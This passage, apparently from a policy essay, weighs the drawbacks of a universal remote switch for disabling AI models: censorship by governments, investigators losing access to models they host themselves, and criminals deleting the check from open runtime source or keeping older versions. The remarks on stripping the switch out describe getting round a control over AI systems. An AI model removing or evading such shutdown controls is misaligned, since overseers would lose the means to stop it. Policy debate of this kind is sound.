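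A government might also use the switch against models that criticised it or answered questions about banned subjects. People who depend on a model for urgent work have another reason to want one that nobody else can turn off. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, written after the July break-in, Boudier (2026) urged companies to prepare an open model on their own servers for investigating attacks. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes the incident's lesson as one of "ownership and control". With a universal switch, investigators could lose access to a model even if it ran on their own servers.

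Another problem is that the criminals the switch is most needed for would delete the check or keep using an older version, which anyone with the source code of an open runtime can do. The letting agency would probably leave the switch in place and bear the risk that someone might misuse the switch.
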